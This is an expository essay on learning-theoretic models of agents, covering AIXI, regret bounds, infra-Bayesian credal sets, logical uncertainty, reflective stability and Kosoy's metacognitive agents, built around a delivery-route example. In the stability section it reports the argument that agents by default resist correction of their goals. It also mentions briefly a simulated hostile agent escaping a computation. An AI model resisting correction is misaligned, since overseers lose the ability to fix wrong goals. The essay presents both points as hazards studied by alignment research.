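# Self-reference, logical uncertainty and reflective stability in learning-theoretic models of agents

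## What the models must do and the learning theory behind them

Learning-theoretic models of agents are mathematical descriptions of systems that start out ignorant of their surroundings and learn about them by acting, while pursuing a goal. The classical theory comes from statistics and computer science and mostly covers agents that are uncertain only about the outside world. A smaller body of work, much of it published on research forums, covers agents that are also uncertain about mathematics, including what their own programs will output, and that can change those programs or build other agents to replace them. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not computed. An agent has *reflective stability* if it could change its goals, decision rule or reasoning but, by its own standards, would keep them. Researchers in this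 area want a model of an agent that is reflectively stable and acts well under logical uncertainty.

An agent plans routes for a delivery firm. Every evening it sends the vans north or south; the better route earns 100 and the worse one 40. The agent has a program that works out the better route from the day's orders, but running it takes an hour, and the delay costs 10. If the agent gives "north" a probability of 0.8, sending the vans north at once is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 on average, while running the program first is worth 100 − 10 = 90, so it should run the program. At a probability of 0.9, the guess would be worth 94, and the agent should skip the run. The agent can also hand the vans over permanently to a rewritten version of itself with a faster routing method. That option is harder to value, because the agent would have to judge thousands of future decisions made by a program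 that it cannot run through in advance.

The orders and the program's code together determine the answer, so nothing in this case is random, and the 0.8 reflects only the computing the agent has yet to do. Standard probability theory does not allow for such a number. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate this with a box that hides an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability can describe a reasoner who does not know which machine the box contains. But it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows which chute the ball will come out of, whereas a real reasoner might have the complete blueprint and still be unable to tell.

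### AIXI, the ideal agent

Learning theory describes an agent's situation with a few objects. The agent's *policy*, π, is a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action. The *environment*, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, based on the same history. The agent does not know μ. It has a *hypothesis class* H, the set of environments it considers. A Bayesian agent also has a *prior*, which gives each member of H a probability before the agent sees any evidence.

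The best-known ideal agent in these terms is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, and its prior favours those with short programs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action at step k as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

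The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal machine, which can run any program, and q is a program representing a possible environment. The last sum includes every q that, given the actions a₁ to a_m, outputs exactly the observations o and rewards r under consideration. Each q has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI multiplies these weights by the total reward, sums over everything it might observe, and picks the best action at each step, working back from the final step m to the present.

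No computer can carry this out, because finding the programs that print a given string requires knowing whether each program ever prints it, and no algorithm can decide that in general. A more basic problem for the route planner is that AIXI has no logical uncertainty to manage. Once AIXI has identified the orders and the routing code, it has in effect already run the code inside the sum, so it would never pay 10 for the hour and would have no use for the 0.8.

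The formula does not handle the handover well either. Every later "max" in it represents AIXI itself choosing a later action by the same formula. A modeller could treat the handover as an event in the outside world, after which AIXI's actions have no effect and some program inside q drives the vans. But that program would have to be computable, and AIXI is not, so AIXI could not consider a successor like itself this way. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it. A real agent is part of its world, smaller than the world, and made of pieces that it or something else can alter.

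The obvious fix is to cap the running time of the programs in the prior. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on the research programme central to this subject, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) observes that such caps typically give agents that are computable but still intractable. A cap also doesn't remove the assumption that the agent stands outside the world.

### Regret and what a bound on it guarantees

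By construction AIXI does as well as possible on average over its prior. Kosoy finds that guarantee too weak, since an agent lives in one world, and a good average over a vast ensemble of worlds need not mean good results in that one. She wants what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, one that holds for each environment in the class separately. In work on agents this usually takes the form of a bound on *regret*, the reward an agent loses over time compared with the best policy for the true environment. If V_T(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ over T steps, then

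$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'} V_T(\pi',\mu)-V_T(\pi,\mu)$$

The comparison policy π′ knows μ from the start and π does not, so regret measures the reward π loses by having to learn. A regret bound is a proof that a single policy π satisfies Reg_T(π, μ) ≤ f(T) for every μ in H, where f(T) grows more slowly than T. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and f(T) = 10√T. After 10,000 steps the agent has lost at most 1,000, or 0.1 per step, and after a million steps at most 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The loss per step shrinks towards zero whichever member of H is true. *Bayesian regret* is the average of Reg_T(π, μ) over the prior.

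On Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A regret bound therefore shows which facts an agent can learn and how quickly. She also takes human evolution as a hint that intelligence carries some performance guarantee across many environments, since humans were selected for gathering berries and running away from lions but can also write code and design rockets. This evidence is modest, because selection among a great many priors may have left one that happens to suit this world.

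Even without other obstacles to learning, a regret bound cannot always grow only moderately with the environment's complexity and the time it takes to get from one state to another. Kosoy shows this with a password game. The agent types bits into a terminal, earns nothing until it has entered the right string of n bits, and then earns reward for as long as it leaves the string unchanged. A policy that knows a 20-bit password enters it in 20 keystrokes. One that doesn't know it needs about half a million attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes, and no agent could do better without knowing the password. Each additional bit of password adds only one bit to the description of the environment but doubles the regret.

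Existing proofs cover much simpler worlds. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and polynomial-time algorithms achieve good bounds if the number of states is small. These results require an environment without *traps*, which are irreversible transitions after which an agent cannot recover good performance. The priors usually do not favor simple explanations, and Kosoy judges them too poor to capture a sophisticated model of the real world.

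### When no hypothesis is true

A regret bound covers only the environments in H. A learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Without that condition, a Bayesian can go wrong even about things it has a correct theory of. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Kosoy describes a learner who watches a stream of bits and has the right hypothesis about the bits in even positions but not about those in odd positions. The learner may fail to settle on the truth about the even bits as well.

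Suppose every bit in the stream is 1. Hypothesis A gives each even bit probability 1 of being 1 and each odd bit probability 0.1. Hypothesis B gives every bit probability 0.5. A therefore assigns each pair of bits probability 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and B assigns it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each pair multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.4. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they fall to about 1 to 10,000 after ten pairs. The learner now treats the even bits as coin tosses. It has discarded A, which predicts those bits perfectly, because A predicts the odd bits badly.

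For beliefs about programs in general, the agent cannot avoid this by using a bigger hypothesis class. A complete hypothesis about programs would specify, for each program, either its output or that it never halts. The true hypothesis would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do so. The truth therefore lies outside every class of computable hypotheses. Practical agents face a tighter limit, because an agent has to be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis it uses. This usually means having enough computing power to simulate the hypothesis, but simulating the world that contains the agent takes more computation than the agent has.

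Other agents cause the same difficulty. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ends. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed solving it with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, which in effect requires someone to have designed the agents to be compatible.

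### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

Kosoy's own answer is to allow hypotheses that make no prediction about some of the data. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution is justified. Convexity means any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it, and closure means the set includes its boundary, so that a worst member exists. In the example of the bits, the agent's hypothesis can be the credal set of all distributions under which the even bits are 1, and no values of the odd bits would count as evidence against it.

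An agent with a set of distributions no longer has a single expected reward to maximise. The usual rule is to choose the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\pi_C=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in C} V_T(\pi,\mu)$$

In the vans example, the program has two possible outputs, and the agent may know only that the probability p of "north" lies between 0.75 and 0.95. Sending the vans north without running the program is then worth 40 + 60p, which is at least 85. Sending them south is worth at most 55, and running the program is worth 90 whatever p is. Under the worst-case rule, the agent therefore runs the program. A Bayesian who used the midpoint, 0.85, would value sending the vans north at 91 and skip the run. Kosoy describes the rule as a game against an opponent called "Murphy", who picks the least favourable distribution that the hypothesis allows.

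The target of learning therefore changes. If the true environment belongs to C, the agent should eventually earn at least what the best policy could have guaranteed against every member of C. The value of this guarantee depends on how narrow C is. If p can be anywhere between 0 and 1, sending the vans north guarantees only 40, and an agent with only that hypothesis would pay for the program every evening forever, even if the answer had been "north" a thousand times in a row. To stop paying, the agent needs narrower sets in its hypothesis class and enough experience to trust one of them.

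Credal sets are also difficult to update, because an agent that revises each distribution separately may reject the plan it made beforehand. Kosoy's *infradistributions* are generalised credal sets that can be updated without contradicting earlier plans. She notes that the update rule is equivalent to one by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in different mathematical language. She calls the resulting theory *infra-Bayesianism*. Its regret analysis is most advanced for bandits, problems in which the agent chooses repeatedly but its choices do not alter the state of the world. The 2023 report lists the extension to full reinforcement learning, where choices do alter the state, as work still to be done.

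There are rival ways to cope without a true hypothesis. In *agnostic* learning the agent aims to do about as well as its nearest hypothesis permits, with a bound of the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu)\le f(T)+c\,T\cdot\min_{\nu\in H} d(\mu,\nu)$$

where d measures the distance between environments and c is a constant. The second term grows in proportion to T, so an agent whose hypotheses are all somewhat wrong may go on losing a fixed amount at every step. Zanette and colleagues have proved a result of this kind, though in a setting that deals with the estimated values of actions in place of whole environments.

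Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, learns a computable deterministic subsequence even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. The failure above is therefore partly due to having only two hypotheses, and a rich enough prior can avoid it. But Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable, and Kosoy lists versions of the theorem for bounded predictors, and for agents that act as well as predict, as open directions. For an agent with limited computing power, the case for credal sets still looks stronger, because a credal set can leave the other bits unspecified within the hypothesis itself, while the alternatives rely on the prior for the same effect.

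### Why an agent cannot always predict itself

An agent may want to know what its own program will do. Even with extra computing power, no program that always halts can correctly predict the action of every agent in every situation. To see why, suppose a program Pred takes the code of any agent and a description of its situation, always halts, and returns the action the agent will take. Build an agent D that must go left or right. D runs Pred on D's own code and present situation. (A standard trick lets a program contain its own code.) If Pred returns "left", D goes right, and otherwise D goes left. D never does what Pred returns, so Pred is wrong about D. Probabilities do not help much, since D can take whichever action Pred rates as less likely.

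Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It excludes only a predictor that is right about every agent able to consult it before acting. An agent that always goes left is still perfectly predictable, to itself and everyone else, and an observer with more time than D can predict D by running it. Because of this argument, a designer cannot require that the agent's beliefs about its own output always be exact, and has to allow some uncertainty in them.

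Exact self-knowledge would be awkward to use in any case. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is already certain that it will take the five, it assigns probability zero to taking the ten. The usual way to calculate the expected payoff of taking the ten is to condition on that action, which would then require dividing zero by zero.

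### Stability of goals, of the decision rule and of trust

The rewritten route planner could serve the original's goals poorly in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is that the new version could have different goals, such as seeking the longest drives instead of the highest earnings. The present agent judges the rewrite by its present goals, finds that earnings would fall, and declines. Soares and Fallenstein hold that, by default, agents have such an incentive to preserve their preferences. They consider this dangerous because an agent given the wrong goal would resist correction. An agent with this incentive may still misjudge which rewrites would preserve its goals.

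An agent could keep its goals but change its decision rule, the procedure that gets from goals and beliefs to an action. It can have good reason to do so. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Say that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that defecting always gives a higher payoff against a fixed move by the other side. An agent that considers only what its move causes will defect, because its move has no causal effect on the copy's. The copy reasons identically, so both get 1. This decision rule is unstable even though the agent's goals are stable, because if the agent could rewrite itself before the copy was made, it would by its own causal standard switch to a rule that cooperates with copies, and get 3.

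Finally, an agent might be unable to conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound, even if the successor shares its goals and its rule. The agent cannot check all of a smarter successor's actions in advance, because it would already have to know everything the successor was going to work out. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about such a successor *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent needs a general argument, and the natural one is that the successor reasons as the agent does, the agent's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's is too. In formal logic, this argument runs into trouble with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the related Löb's theorem. An agent could therefore have every reason to keep its goals and its rule and still be unable to approve any successor, even an exact copy.

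### How the work developed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much to shape these problems. Its 2014 agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, treats logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection as separate problems and relies on formal logic to study successors. MIRI researchers later produced logical inductors, algorithms whose prices for mathematical statements no efficient trader can exploit without limit. Kosoy, an independent researcher supported by MIRI, set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She explained in an interview with Will Petillo that it starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory and tries to add what they lack. In 2019 she proposed *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which the learner has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. The 2023 report renames the idea *metacognitive agents* because "reinforcement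 learning" implies an environment without traps, which the newer version does not assume. Kosoy has since completed a master's thesis on regret in an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits and recorded a lecture series in the winter of 2024. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of brief research notes, links to calls for new students from February 2025 and January 2026. An unsigned review note under the forum copy of *The Learning Theoretic Agenda* (2023) states that there are more problems ready for work than people available to work on them.

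## Giving the agent a computer and beliefs about what programs output

The route planner needs a probability for what its own routing program will output, and a way to improve that estimate with less computation than an hour's run every evening. Kosoy's 2019 proposal, Turing reinforcement learning, treats the computer as a part of the agent's surroundings that it can act on and learn about. She made the proposal in a forum discussion with Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and wanted a theory of agents to account for what they learn from logic. She described the idea and argued for it informally, without a theorem, and called it half-baked at the time.

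### Programs as actions and as parts of hypotheses

An ordinary reinforcement learner has one channel to the world, through which it sends actions and receives observations and rewards. Kosoy adds a second channel, to a computer. The agent can submit any program with a limit on its running time, and it sees the output if the program finishes within that limit. If the limit is an hour, a program that needs three hours and one that would run forever both return nothing, so the agent cannot tell from a single run which of the two it has submitted.

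The agent's prior already includes the assumption that the same program on the same input always gives the same output. A designer could build in more knowledge of how programs behave. Kosoy doubts that this could go as far as proving theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, while keeping the algorithm even weakly feasible.

The agent's hypotheses can now describe parts of the world by naming programs. For example, the agent can hypothesize that the better route each evening is the output of program P1 on that day's orders, even if it has never run P1. This hypothesis leaves the weather and next week's orders open, so it is an incomplete hypothesis of the kind that credal sets represent.

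This changes how the agent allocates its computing time. Kosoy observes that the allocation is static in classical reinforcement learning, because a hypothesis is either in the prior or not. Suppose the prior contains 1,000 hypotheses and the agent needs a second to work out the consequences of each. Every decision then takes about 17 minutes, and a hypothesis that needs an hour probably has to be left out. In Turing reinforcement learning, a hypothesis can be in the prior and take almost no computing time until the agent runs the program it names. Running a program is an action, and the agent can learn when it is worthwhile. With the payoffs given above, the planner should run P1 when it assigns "north" a probability between 1/2 and 5/6. Once it has learned that P1 outputs "north" on 95% of Mondays, guessing "north" on a Monday has an expected payoff of 97, and it can skip the run.

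Kosoy expected that regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses would give such an agent better guarantees than a classical learner with the same resources would have, but she had not worked out the details.

An agent like this can change its mind about the world because of a program's output, without observing anything new in the world. If P1 returns "south", the planner's probability that north is the better route drops from 0.8 to 0, although no order has arrived and no van has moved. Kosoy remarks that someone who could see only the agent's beliefs about the physical world would think it was updating on secret evidence.

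A hypothesis could even consist of nothing but a program, such as "the forecasts that program X outputs are reliable". Demski asked whether a Turing reinforcement learner could use such hypotheses to match any agent that revises its beliefs by thinking. The learner would run that agent as a program and learn to trust it. Kosoy was fairly sure it could. But a learner whose hypotheses were all opaque programs would need far too much data and computing time, so she would use opaque programs only as components of hypotheses that also have some visible structure.

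### Reasoning before observing

Demski had suggested that an agent can learn a great deal about a situation by reasoning, before it has observed the situation at all. Kosoy's argument that her proposal captures this uses two programs that compute the same function. P1 is short and slow, though not so slow that the agent cannot run it. P2 is long and fast. If xₜ is the list of orders on day t, the hypotheses are

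$$\begin{aligned}
H_1&:\ \text{the better route on day } t \text{ is } P_1(x_t)\\
H_2&:\ \text{the better route on day } t \text{ is } P_2(x_t)\\
M&:\ P_1(x)=P_2(x)\ \text{for every } x
\end{aligned}$$

H1 and H2 are about the world, while M is purely mathematical. In the planner's case, P1 might try every possible sequence of stops, which takes a few lines of code and an hour of computing. P2 might be a large program full of shortcuts that finishes in a second. H1 and H2 are both true, but H2 is more useful. An agent that knows only H1 has to wait for P1 and earns 90 an evening, while one that knows H2 earns 100.

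H2 is much harder to learn from experience because it is much longer. Suppose H1 takes 20 bits to write down, H2 takes 200, and each evening gives the agent one bit of evidence, namely which route was better. There are about a million hypotheses of 20 bits. If the false ones predict the better route correctly about half the time, each evening eliminates half of those that remain, and H1 stands out after some 20 evenings. There are 2^200 hypotheses of 200 bits, so H2 needs something like 200 evenings.

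The agent can learn M without using the vans. In its idle hours it makes up lists of orders, runs P1 and P2 on each list and compares the outputs. M is about as long as H2, since a statement of M has to include P2, so the agent needs about 200 comparisons. Each takes an hour, nearly all of it spent running P1. If the agent has ten idle hours a day and starts on day 20, when H1 has become likely, it finishes around day 40. H1 and M together imply H2, so the agent can then route the vans with P2 and earn 100. This takes 20 evenings of physical data, while learning H2 directly would have taken 200. From day 40 to day 200, the agent also earns 1,600 more than one that knows H1 and never looks for a faster program.

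This reduces the data the agent needs, but not the number of programs it must search. Two hundred comparisons are enough to distinguish P2 from its rivals, yet an agent that tried all 2^200 candidates in turn would never reach it. The agent needs a class of hypotheses about programs with enough structure to guide the search. This is why Kosoy later turned to query learning, in which a learner chooses which inputs to test an unknown machine on. The evidence for M is also statistical, so unlike a proof, it might not cover the longest real lists. If the made-up lists are shorter than real ones, P1 and P2 could agree on all 200 of them and still differ on the busiest evening of the year.

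Kosoy thinks the argument could plausibly be made into a rigorous requirement. The requirement would be that, for any purely mathematical hypothesis M and any hypothesis H about the world, the agent should learn to exploit the two together once it has enough computed data for the complexity of M and enough physical data for the complexity of H. A more complex M would then never increase the amount of physical data the agent needs. She proposed this as a goal and did not give an algorithm that achieves it.

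### Core, envelope and computational universes

The later version of the proposal, the metacognitive agent, has the same two channels. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls them the external interface, for actions and observations in the world, and the internal interface, for running programs and reading their outputs. The learning part of the agent is the *core*, and the computer that runs programs for it is the *envelope*. Each action therefore has two components, and so does each observation:

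$$A=A_0\times A_1,\qquad O=O_0\times O_1$$

A₀ and O₀ belong to the external world, and A₁ and O₁ belong to the envelope. At a given moment, the planner's external action might be to keep the vans waiting, while its internal action is to run P1 on today's orders. Kosoy speculates that the model could also fit humans, in particular their conscious reasoning. Part of a person's inner mental life would then be input and output through the internal interface.

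The core represents its uncertainty about what programs output as beliefs about computational universes. A *computational universe* is one complete assignment of outputs to programs, whether or not it is correct, and Γ is the set of all of them. If there are just two programs and each outputs a single bit, Γ has four members, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). One is true, and the other three are logically impossible because a program's output could not have been different. The core does not yet know which one is true, so it treats all four as open. The hypothesis that the two programs agree is the credal set of all distributions that put their whole weight on (0,0) and (1,1), without specifying which of the two is true. M is a hypothesis of this kind, with infinitely many inputs in place of one bit for each program.

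With n one-bit programs there are 2ⁿ universes, and a realistic Γ is infinite. The designer can shrink it by allowing only assignments that satisfy some consistency conditions. These conditions must be weak enough to keep learning tractable, and Kosoy notes that conditions this weak cannot single out the true universe.

Her own example uses lambda terms. The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which every program is a function and computation means substituting arguments into functions. In the term (λx. x) y, for instance, the function λx. x returns its argument, so the term reduces to y. Two terms are *β-equivalent* if such substitutions, forwards or backwards, turn one into the other. In this setting, a computational universe specifies whether each pair of terms is equivalent. A designer might require that if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. A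 program outputs 1 exactly when its term is equivalent to the term for 1, so questions about what a program outputs become questions about equivalence.

Beliefs about Γ affect what the agent does only if they are connected to beliefs about the world. In infra-Bayesian theory a hypothesis about the world takes the form of a *law*, a rule giving, for each policy, the set of outcome distributions the hypothesis allows. A *metalaw* is a law that covers the computational universe and the external world together:

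$$\Lambda:\ \Pi\to\Box\big(\Gamma\times(A\times O)^{\omega}\big)$$

Here Π is the set of policies, (A × O)^ω is the set of infinite sequences of actions and observations, and □X is the set of credal sets over X. The metalaw takes a policy and returns a set of joint distributions over the true universe and everything the agent will do and see through both interfaces.

H1 gives a simple metalaw for a single evening. P1 outputs "north" or "south" on today's orders, and either the north or the south route is better, which makes four combinations. H1 allows any distribution over the two combinations that match and gives the other two probability zero. The agent can therefore learn about the routes from the program, and about the program from the routes. If the core runs P1 and reads "north", it knows that the north route is better. If it sends the vans north on a guess and they earn 100, it learns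 a mathematical fact without running P1, namely that P1 outputs "north" on today's orders.

A Bayesian could describe the same situation in two steps, with a distribution over Γ and then a separate environment for each universe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that this does not work for infradistributions, because they have no counterpart to the theorem that splits any joint probability distribution into a marginal and conditionals. Suppose the agent has no idea how likely a traffic jam is, but knows that the probability is the same whether P1 outputs "north" or "south". If it keeps a separate credal set for each universe, each set will contain every probability from 0 to 1. This allows a jam to be certain in one universe and impossible in the other, so the agent has lost the knowledge that the two probabilities are equal. A metalaw keeps that knowledge because it describes the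 universe and the world jointly.

The model also assumes that running most programs on the envelope does no irreversible harm. A single experiment in the world can harm an agent permanently, but a computer that has run a useless program is normally ready for the next one. Kosoy accepts that there are exceptions, since a program might exploit a hardware flaw or simulate a hostile agent that escapes the simulation. An agent dogmatically certain that computing is harmless would be vulnerable to both. She tentatively suggests somewhat randomising the exact code the agent runs each time, but has not developed this idea into a proof.

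### Writing the prior as a program

An agent can join its beliefs about programs to its beliefs about the world in two ways. In the direct way, used so far, the agent has explicit models of the world that refer to Γ where needed. A model of the delivery business would contain streets, vans and customers, and one reference to P1. Kosoy thinks it might be more interesting to put all beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent then has a single program, ζ, that generates possible worlds at random, and its beliefs about the world all follow from its beliefs about the output of ζ.

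She suggests the Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses, for ζ. Sampling from ζ means drawing a program p, with shorter programs more likely, and taking whatever p outputs as the world. No ordinary computer can do this for every p, but a machine could if it had a hypothetical device that always answered questions about β-equivalence correctly, since it could check whether p is equivalent to any given output.

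The agent has no such device, but each member of Γ is a complete list of answers to the same questions. The answers may be wrong, but they have the right form, so ζ can use any universe γ in place of the device. The result, written ζ^γ, is the distribution over worlds that the Solomonoff prior would give if γ were true. If θ is the agent's distribution over Γ, its probability for a world w is

$$\Pr(w)=\sum_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\theta(\gamma)\,\zeta^{\gamma}(w)$$

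with an integral in place of the sum when Γ is infinite. An infra-Bayesian agent has a credal set in place of the single θ.

The formula separates ordinary uncertainty about which program the world follows from uncertainty about what a program outputs. Suppose the world follows either program p, with probability 0.75, or program q, with probability 0.25. The agent knows that q makes south the better route tomorrow. It has not run p, and gives a probability of 0.8 to the universe in which p makes north better. Its probability that north is better is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. If it runs p and the output is "north", the probability rises to 0.75, and the agent is uncertain only about which program the world follows. If the output is "south", the probability falls to 0. If the agent instead waits a day and sees that north is better, it learns both that the world follows p and that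 p outputs "north".

In this scheme, "the world follows program p" is a simple hypothesis whenever p is short, however long p takes to run. AIXI also gives short programs high weight, but it has to know what all of them output. A prior that caps running time avoids this requirement by excluding slow programs, but the true program may be one of them. A quoted prior can include slow programs. Suppose p is an exact physical model of the city and would take a thousand years to compute one day of traffic. The agent will never see p's output for tomorrow, but it might learn from smaller programs of the same type that traffic in such models nearly always thins out after eight in the evening, and it can use that regularity to plan. It would then have the right hypothesis about the world but know only part of what that hypothesis implies.

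*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that the agent can in principle avoid the problem of having no true hypothesis about the external world, because some program exactly describes the world if it is computable. Even the hypothesis that the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior is computationally simple in this framework, because the agent only has to write it down. But the halting problem makes the same problem return in Γ, so Kosoy calls the setting "inherently nonrealizable". The agent therefore still needs credal sets for its beliefs about programs.

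I would count this as progress, mainly because of where the difficulty ends up.

The agent meets the world only once, and some of its mistakes there are permanent, but it can query the envelope as often as time allows. Shifting its uncertainty from the world to the programs therefore makes evidence easier to get. The construction does not settle how much of Γ an agent could learn in a reasonable time. A hypothesis that is true but takes too much computation to run is useful only to the extent that the agent can find regularities in it, and for some programs it may find none. In a later review of her own report, Kosoy wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

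### Whether the agent also needs logic

The core runs programs, looks for patterns in the outputs and forms expectations about other programs. No part of these models proves theorems. In the 2019 discussion, Demski argued for giving logic a larger role.

Kosoy held that a hypothesis can be judged by its predictive accuracy alone, without asking whether its internal propositions obey a logic. Demski replied that the same reasoning would make prediction unnecessary too, since an agent ultimately cares about reward and could judge strategies by the reward they bring, without asking them to predict anything. This is *model-free* reinforcement learning, and a good enough strategy could make predictions internally if they helped. Yet people expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn by predicting, because rewards are often rare, predictions can be checked all the time, and practice at prediction,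 the easier task, makes the agent better at getting reward. Demski thought that logic could help in the same way. Computations offer plentiful feedback, and an agent that set itself mathematical puzzles might become better at reasoning about everything else. He did not want to limit the puzzles to questions that an algorithm can always settle, since any such limit might exclude something useful.

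Kosoy answered that Demski was thinking about what happens inside the algorithm, while she was asking what desiderata the algorithm satisfies. She argued that researchers can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but ought to be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. Regret bounds are stated in terms of reward, not prediction, but the algorithms she uses to prove them rely on *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then updates. Such an agent has to predict, because it updates by comparing predictions with observations, so prediction can be justified starting from reward. She knew of no similar argument for logic, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. She did not reject the idea of the puzzles, but wanted a precise statement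 of the advantage they are supposed to bring.

Demski's best example was chess. An agent that has learned the rules, perhaps indirectly and without having played, should be able to work out good strategies by thinking. Its skill should be limited by thinking time, and the number of games it has played should matter little. Kosoy objected that the agent must have learned the rules from some sequence of experiences, and that philosophical puzzles about agents easily become meaningless when that sequence is left out. Demski agreed that there must be such a sequence, but argued that it can be long enough to teach the rules and still far too short to teach good play.

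The argument from H1, H2 and M covers part of this case. The rules of chess define a short program that finds the best move by searching every continuation, and a strong player resembles a long, fast program that mostly agrees with it. The full search is so slow that the agent can compare the two only in positions with few pieces left, and it has to extrapolate to the rest. Demski had this in mind when he suggested that an agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run and then apply them to programs it cannot. Kosoy thought the idea had merit and that her proposal could accommodate it without formal logic. Whether such extrapolation is reliable depends on the regularities in the agent's hypothesis class, and neither had a result about that.

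They also differed over agents that can read each other's source code. Demski observed that a single game between such agents is somewhat like a repeated one, since each can work out how the other would respond. In many earlier models, the agents prove theorems about each other, which Kosoy considered poorly motivated. She would instead study a population of learners who meet in pairs for single games and see each other's code, so that they learn from experience how to reason about code.

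She also described a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. Both programs run at once and must always have an answer ready, and at every step there is a small probability that the run ends and the current answers count. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs can cooperate by simulation alone, without proving anything. Each program starts with "cooperate", simulates its opponent, and copies the opponent's answer as soon as the simulation produces one. Suppose the simulation takes five steps and each step has a 1% chance of being the last. Against a program that always defects, there is then about a 5% chance that the run ends before the copier switches to "defect". If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5, the defector averages about 0.05 × 5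 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Kosoy stated that two copiers are in equilibrium when the chance of ending at each step is low enough.

Demski did propose a requirement, which he credited to Jack Gallagher. Theorists should analyse a decision problem as one of a sequence, because a learner cannot be expected to get every case right, but the agent itself should not be given the sequence. He used this requirement to criticise one of his earlier proposals, averaging decision theory, which picks the strategy with the best average record over a training sequence. That leaves the human trainers to decide which past cases resemble the present one. A capable agent should find the relevant comparisons itself, including hypothetical ones that it has only computed. The requirement is a desideratum in Kosoy's sense, though it is less exact than a regret bound.

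Kosoy later asked Demski for a concrete scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it did not respect logic. By respecting logic, Demski meant giving probability one to statements with a reasonably short proof, or probability zero to contradictions. He replied that he had no such scenario and did not think an agent was defective for lacking this property. He objected that we learn less about how a capable agent thinks from a theory that leaves out the agent's logical reasoning, even if the agent it describes performs well.

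That concession leaves no known task on which an agent with built-in logic must beat one that learns from running programs, so Kosoy's decision to leave logic out is reasonable on that evidence. Demski's intuitions were still productive, since Kosoy's argument about H1, H2 and M was an attempt to make one of them precise. Demski also already had logical induction, a theory that treats mathematical belief directly. He valued it because it had shown him what doing well at mathematical conjecture could mean, but he conceded that it was far too slow to be how people make conjectures.

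## Stating what the agent must achieve, with and without irreversible mistakes

An agent with a computer can get more reward than one without, but less than an agent that already knows what every program outputs. A regret bound compares the agent with an optimal policy, so a designer has to decide how much that policy may know about programs. Kosoy uses regret for a metalaw, which describes the computational universe and the external world together. Any metalaw implies two ordinary laws about the external world alone, and she argues that regret for either would be a poor substitute.

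### How much the best policy may know

Let V_T(π, Λ) be the total reward that policy π can expect over T steps in the worst case that the metalaw Λ allows. Regret is the gap between the best such guarantee and the agent's own:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_T(\pi',\Lambda)-V_T(\pi,\Lambda),\qquad V_T(\pi,\Lambda)=\min_{\theta\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\theta[r_1+\dots+r_T]$$

Both π and π′ may run programs, and the time this takes counts against both. A *metacognitive regret bound* is a proof that, under a single policy, this gap grows more slowly than T for every metalaw in the policy's hypothesis class.

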